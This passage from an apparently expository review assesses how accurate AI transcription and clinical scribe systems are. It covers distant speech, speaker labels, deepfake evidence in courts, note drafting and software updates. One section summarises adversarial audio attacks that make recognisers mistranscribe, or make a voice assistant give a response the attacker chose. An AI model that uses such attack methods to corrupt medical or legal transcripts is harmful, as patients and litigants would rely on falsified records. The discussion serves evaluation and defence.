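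Newer systems still have trouble with distant speech. *FFASR* (2026) compared 24 recognisers, which all had error rates between 3.8% and 5.4% on speech close to the microphone. With a distant microphone and loud noise, the two smallest versions of Whisper reached 117% and 137%, because they repeated phrases or made up sentences where there was only noise. Mansoor and colleagues tested dictation systems on recordings of audiobook sentences played in a room where several people were talking. The systems got between 38.7% and 94.9% of the words wrong, mostly by leaving them out. Gemini often returned nothing within the 30 seconds allowed.

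A microphone close to each speaker helps reduce errors. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) tested Google's NotebookLM on 12 practice consultations between medical students and actors playing patients, recorded by a ceiling microphone. NotebookLM substituted or dropped 7.2% of the patients' words but only 1.9% of the students'. When people read six of the transcripts aloud near a better microphone, NotebookLM made fewer errors, though it still made some. The readers also didn't interrupt each other, which probably explains part of the improvement. In the original consultations, people talked over each other about 17 times per consultation, and these overlaps accounted for 19.1% of the word errors.

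Recording each person on a separate channel lets the software transcribe overlapping speakers one at a time. In a small room, though, each microphone picks up the other person, so some words may appear twice or under the wrong name. Close microphones don't make casual speech easy to transcribe. In Harrington and colleagues' test, each speaker wore a microphone around the neck in a quiet room, and errors still made up about 10% of the transcripts.

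Sometimes an interpreter makes a mistake before the words reach the microphone. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. They repeated nearly all the errors made in translating patients, but only two or three of the ten made in translating clinicians, perhaps because they could use the clinician's own words. If anyone suspects an error, a court or hospital that has kept the audio can have a second interpreter check the original speech.

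### Edited and synthetic speech

Recognisers transcribe synthetic speech quite well. Whisper scored 4.4 on it in Speech Robust Bench, where lower is better, about a ninth of its score on conversation recorded at a distance. A forged confession could therefore get a cleaner transcript than a genuine police interview, and perhaps stronger certificates too.

Courts have begun to hear arguments about forged recordings. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes an Iowa case in which the defendant argued that AI could have produced a video of a sexual assault. The state's supreme court allowed the video as evidence. The victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the defence had no evidence of manipulation. A sound recording usually has fewer such details. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *AI-Generated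 Voice Claim* that the Delhi High Court ordered a forensic laboratory to examine a recording of an alleged extortion call after a claim that the voice was AI-generated.

The opposite risk is that someone dismisses a genuine recording as fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that guidance for Canadian judges covers both risks and advises them to base their decisions on the rest of the evidence, not speculation. In the United States, OpenAI and Meta have warned that courts may struggle to identify deepfakes, though *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports few cases so far.

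Software that detects synthetic speech can also be certified, but current certificates are weak. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae et al., 2026) calculates upper limits on how often a detector would accept synthetic speech as genuine. For six speech generators, the limits ranged from 14% to 52%. Retraining the detector on each generator's output lowered them to between 6% and 27%. The true rates may be well below these limits, but a forger can use a generator that the detector has not encountered. When the researchers simulated the acoustics of different rooms, they could certify the detector's answer for only about one clip in ten.

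A digital signature is better evidence that nobody has edited a recording. When the recording ends, the recorder computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The signature check fails if anyone later changes even one sample or converts the file to another format, so the court has to keep the original as well as any working copies. A signature can't prove that the voice was real, because someone could play synthetic speech into the microphone. Signing an old recording also can't show what happened to it before the signing, so signatures are more useful for depositions and hearings than for a phone call that turns up in a dispute.

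### Conditions that nobody tested

Accuracy can collapse when new recordings don't resemble the tested ones. In Shah and colleagues' tests, Canary got 3.2% of words wrong on Spanish audiobooks, but its error rate rose by 205 percentage points on accented Spanish. Whisper large-v2 was slightly worse on the audiobooks but handled the accents far better. A clinic in Mexico City or a court in Miami could not have predicted Canary's trouble with accents from the audiobook results.

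The remedy is to test with recordings from the place where people will use the product. Jaiswal and colleagues call for recordings of real multilingual consultations to test clinical scribes in India. Collecting them takes time and requires the patients' consent, and a local test can still miss groups of speakers who arrive later.

### Deliberate attacks

Two papers from June 2026 show what attacks outside a certified radius can do. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked real-time transcription and raised the word error rate on audiobook recordings from about 2% to 35.6%. The added sound was 20 decibels quieter than the speech. The radius in the earlier example covered only changes at least 65 decibels quieter than the speech, so a certificate of that size would be valid but would not cover this attack.

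In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences against an attack that manipulates speech in a way that doesn't fit the usual assumption of a little added noise. The attack raised error rates on English audiobooks from between 5% and 7% to between 57% and 79%. They conclude that resistance to added noise can make a recogniser look more secure than it is.

Both attacks aimed to cause as many errors as possible, and a transcript with a third of its words wrong would look broken. To change a verdict or a prescription, an attacker would need to place a few chosen errors in an otherwise normal transcript, which is harder. It may still be possible, since the attackers in Shamsaie and Modarressi's study could make a voice assistant give a response they chose.

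Few people would gain from attacking a clinic's dictation system, because there are other ways to get the same result. A patient who wants a stronger painkiller can lie about the pain, and an employee with access to the records can edit the note. Criminals might try to make a hospital's dictation system unusable and demand money, but they can already extort the hospital by locking its computers.

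Motives are clearer in legal disputes. A side that records a deposition, as Hughey's lawyer did, has the file before the software transcribes it, and a dishonest lawyer could alter the audio so that the software mistranscribes an awkward answer. Someone who suspects they are being secretly recorded might also want to make any transcript useless. But editing the transcript would be much easier than attacking the recogniser, and either would fail if the other side played its own copy of the audio.

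There seem to be no public reports of such an attack on a medical or court transcript. Accidental errors are common, so a court or clinic with a limited budget should deal with those first. Much of that work would also help against attacks. The manipulated sound is meant to leave the speech intelligible to people, so a person who compares the transcript with the audio has a good chance of catching the change. A second recogniser is a weaker check, because Liao and colleagues' recordings also caused error rates of about 40% in recognisers of a different design. A large disagreement between the two transcripts would still be a warning.

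### Speaker labels and punctuation

A certificate for the words "I was there" is of little use if the transcript attributes them to the wrong person. *Slots Are Not Speakers* reports that 40.1% of the words in the four Indian Supreme Court hearings described earlier had the wrong speaker label. Linking stretches of the same voice cut this to 5.1%. When the researchers gave the software the correct speakers and times, only 0.9% of the words had the wrong label.

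The linking step found 20 of the 23 speakers in the largest hearing, so three people's words went to someone else. In the smallest, with five speakers, it made the labelling slightly worse. Without the linking step, one label covered five of the 13 people on a business call over more than an hour.

Software separates two speakers more easily, but still not reliably. In Nolan and Burke's practice consultations, NotebookLM made mistakes at 7.3% of the points where the speaker changed or seemed to change, and attributed an average of 48 words per visit to the wrong person. About five of the 15 mistakes in a typical visit altered the meaning. The number of mistakes ranged from 2 to 47 per visit, so the average is a poor predictor for any one visit.

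*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how ambient scribes work, warns that they can record a clinician's question as the patient's statement. Suppose a doctor asks "No allergies?" and the patient says "Only penicillin". If the transcript attributes the question to the patient and drops the question mark, it contains a false denial of allergies even though every word is correct.

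Clinical conversations seem to be harder to label by speaker than general ones. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) found more errors in them, partly because people took turns quickly and often overlapped. Retraining narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *DeEscalWild* (2026) reports that in police recordings, software often merges people with similar voices or roles, such as two officers giving commands, and gets worse as recordings get longer. Merging two officers could matter a great deal in a case about which one gave an order.

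If each speaker has a separate microphone, the software can label speakers by channel instead of by voice. If people share a microphone, they can say their names at the start to give the software a sample of each voice. This doesn't help with someone who walks in later, and a person still has to check the labels on any answer that matters.

Punctuation errors are easy to overlook because scorers usually remove punctuation before they calculate a word error rate, so "You signed it?" and "You signed it." count as identical. Harrington and colleagues noticed several punctuation errors in their test of a recogniser, including a question mark after "they" in the middle of an utterance, but didn't count them. Such errors may be rare in some products, since *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports none in six scribes. A developer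 can make a certificate cover punctuation by counting a noisy run as a success only if the punctuation matches too. Fewer runs will then succeed, because the difference between a question and a statement may be a slight rise in the voice.

### From the transcript to the note

A doctor usually reads the note, not the transcript, and a perfect transcript doesn't guarantee a good note. The six scribes in the comparison just mentioned received separate ratings for their transcripts and notes. One had an excellent transcript but only a good note, while two others had good transcripts and excellent notes.

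*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of why facts go missing. The researchers had a language model draft notes for 3,000 real primary-care visits in the United States and compared the notes with the patients' records. Another model then assigned a cause to each missing fact.

| Why the fact was missing | Share of missing facts |
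|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's existing records | 32.9% |
| The clinician saw or measured it but never said it aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the drafting model left it out | 14.9% |
| The speakers only implied it | 11.2% |
| The clinician used everyday words where the record has a precise term | 2.6% |
| The recogniser garbled it | 0.8% |
| Other | 5.6% |

By this count, drafting lost almost 19 times as many facts as recognition. The true ratio is probably lower, because the model that assigned the causes read only the transcript and could easily have missed a recognition error that read fluently. The table also leaves out false additions. Even so, certifying the recogniser would not prevent most of these omissions.

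Fox and colleagues' audit also covers additions and wrong details. One of their three scribes, Scribe A, received written transcripts instead of audio, so it could not make speech recognition errors. Reviewers still confirmed at least one failure in 21.3% of its notes. In 22 consultations, it left out a diagnosis the clinician had stated. In another, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint and immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

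The two scribes that worked from audio had failures in 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes. The difference doesn't measure recognition errors, because the products had different ways of writing notes. Some of their worst mistakes clearly came from drafting. Both wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. If a doctor believed that, a patient having a heart attack might not get aspirin. The note would have been dangerous even if the transcript had correctly marked the answer "(inaudible)".

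These percentages depend heavily on what the reviewers count as a failure. The same AI model confirmed 79.0% of a sample of suspected errors when given a lenient instruction, but only 9.3% when given a strict one. A hospital comparing two scribes therefore needs results from the same reviewers applying the same standard.

An automatic check of the note against the transcript finds additions and alterations much better than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI checkers on pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. The checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something had been omitted. Guessing would get 50%. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note worked better, but it could still fail if the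 note mentioned the missing fact in passing somewhere else.

Software can also ask the clinician about gaps. Cohen and colleagues simulated this with up to five short questions per visit, and the share of facts in the notes rose only from 46.9% to 48.8%. About 8% of the questions made the note worse, often because the software rewrote a part that was already right. A camera can help with things that nobody says aloud, as *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found with medicine labels. But it can also introduce errors. Of that scribe's 46 errors, 36 were wrong entries and 10 were omissions. The simplest safeguard is to link each statement in the note to the passage of the transcript and audio that supports it. This makes unsupported statements easy to spot, but it doesn't reveal omissions.

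### Updates to the software

A vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight, which voids any certificate for the old version, and customers may not know about the change. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could record only the dates they collected the notes. NotebookLM was running on Gemini 2.5 Flash when Nolan and Burke tested it in May and June 2025. A clinic that uses the product today can't assume that their figures still apply.

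A contract can require the vendor to print the software version on every transcript, give notice of updates and keep the old version running until the customer has tested the new one. Customers can also check for unannounced changes by transcribing the same set of recordings every night. If an update changes one sentence in 100, a set of 300 sentences has a 95% chance of containing at least one change. Some services return slightly different text each time even without an update, so the customer first has to measure that variation. An update could also cause a rare drug name that isn't in the set to be transcribed incorrectly without anyone noticing.

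A retest of an updated scribe has to cover the notes as well as the transcripts, because the vendor may have changed only the model that writes the notes.

Courts have a further problem because appeals can take years. The New York case with the unusable transcript lasted nearly nine years after sentencing, and few vendors are likely to keep a recogniser running that long. If the certified version no longer exists, an appeal court can't repeat the test and can only read the old results or play the recording.
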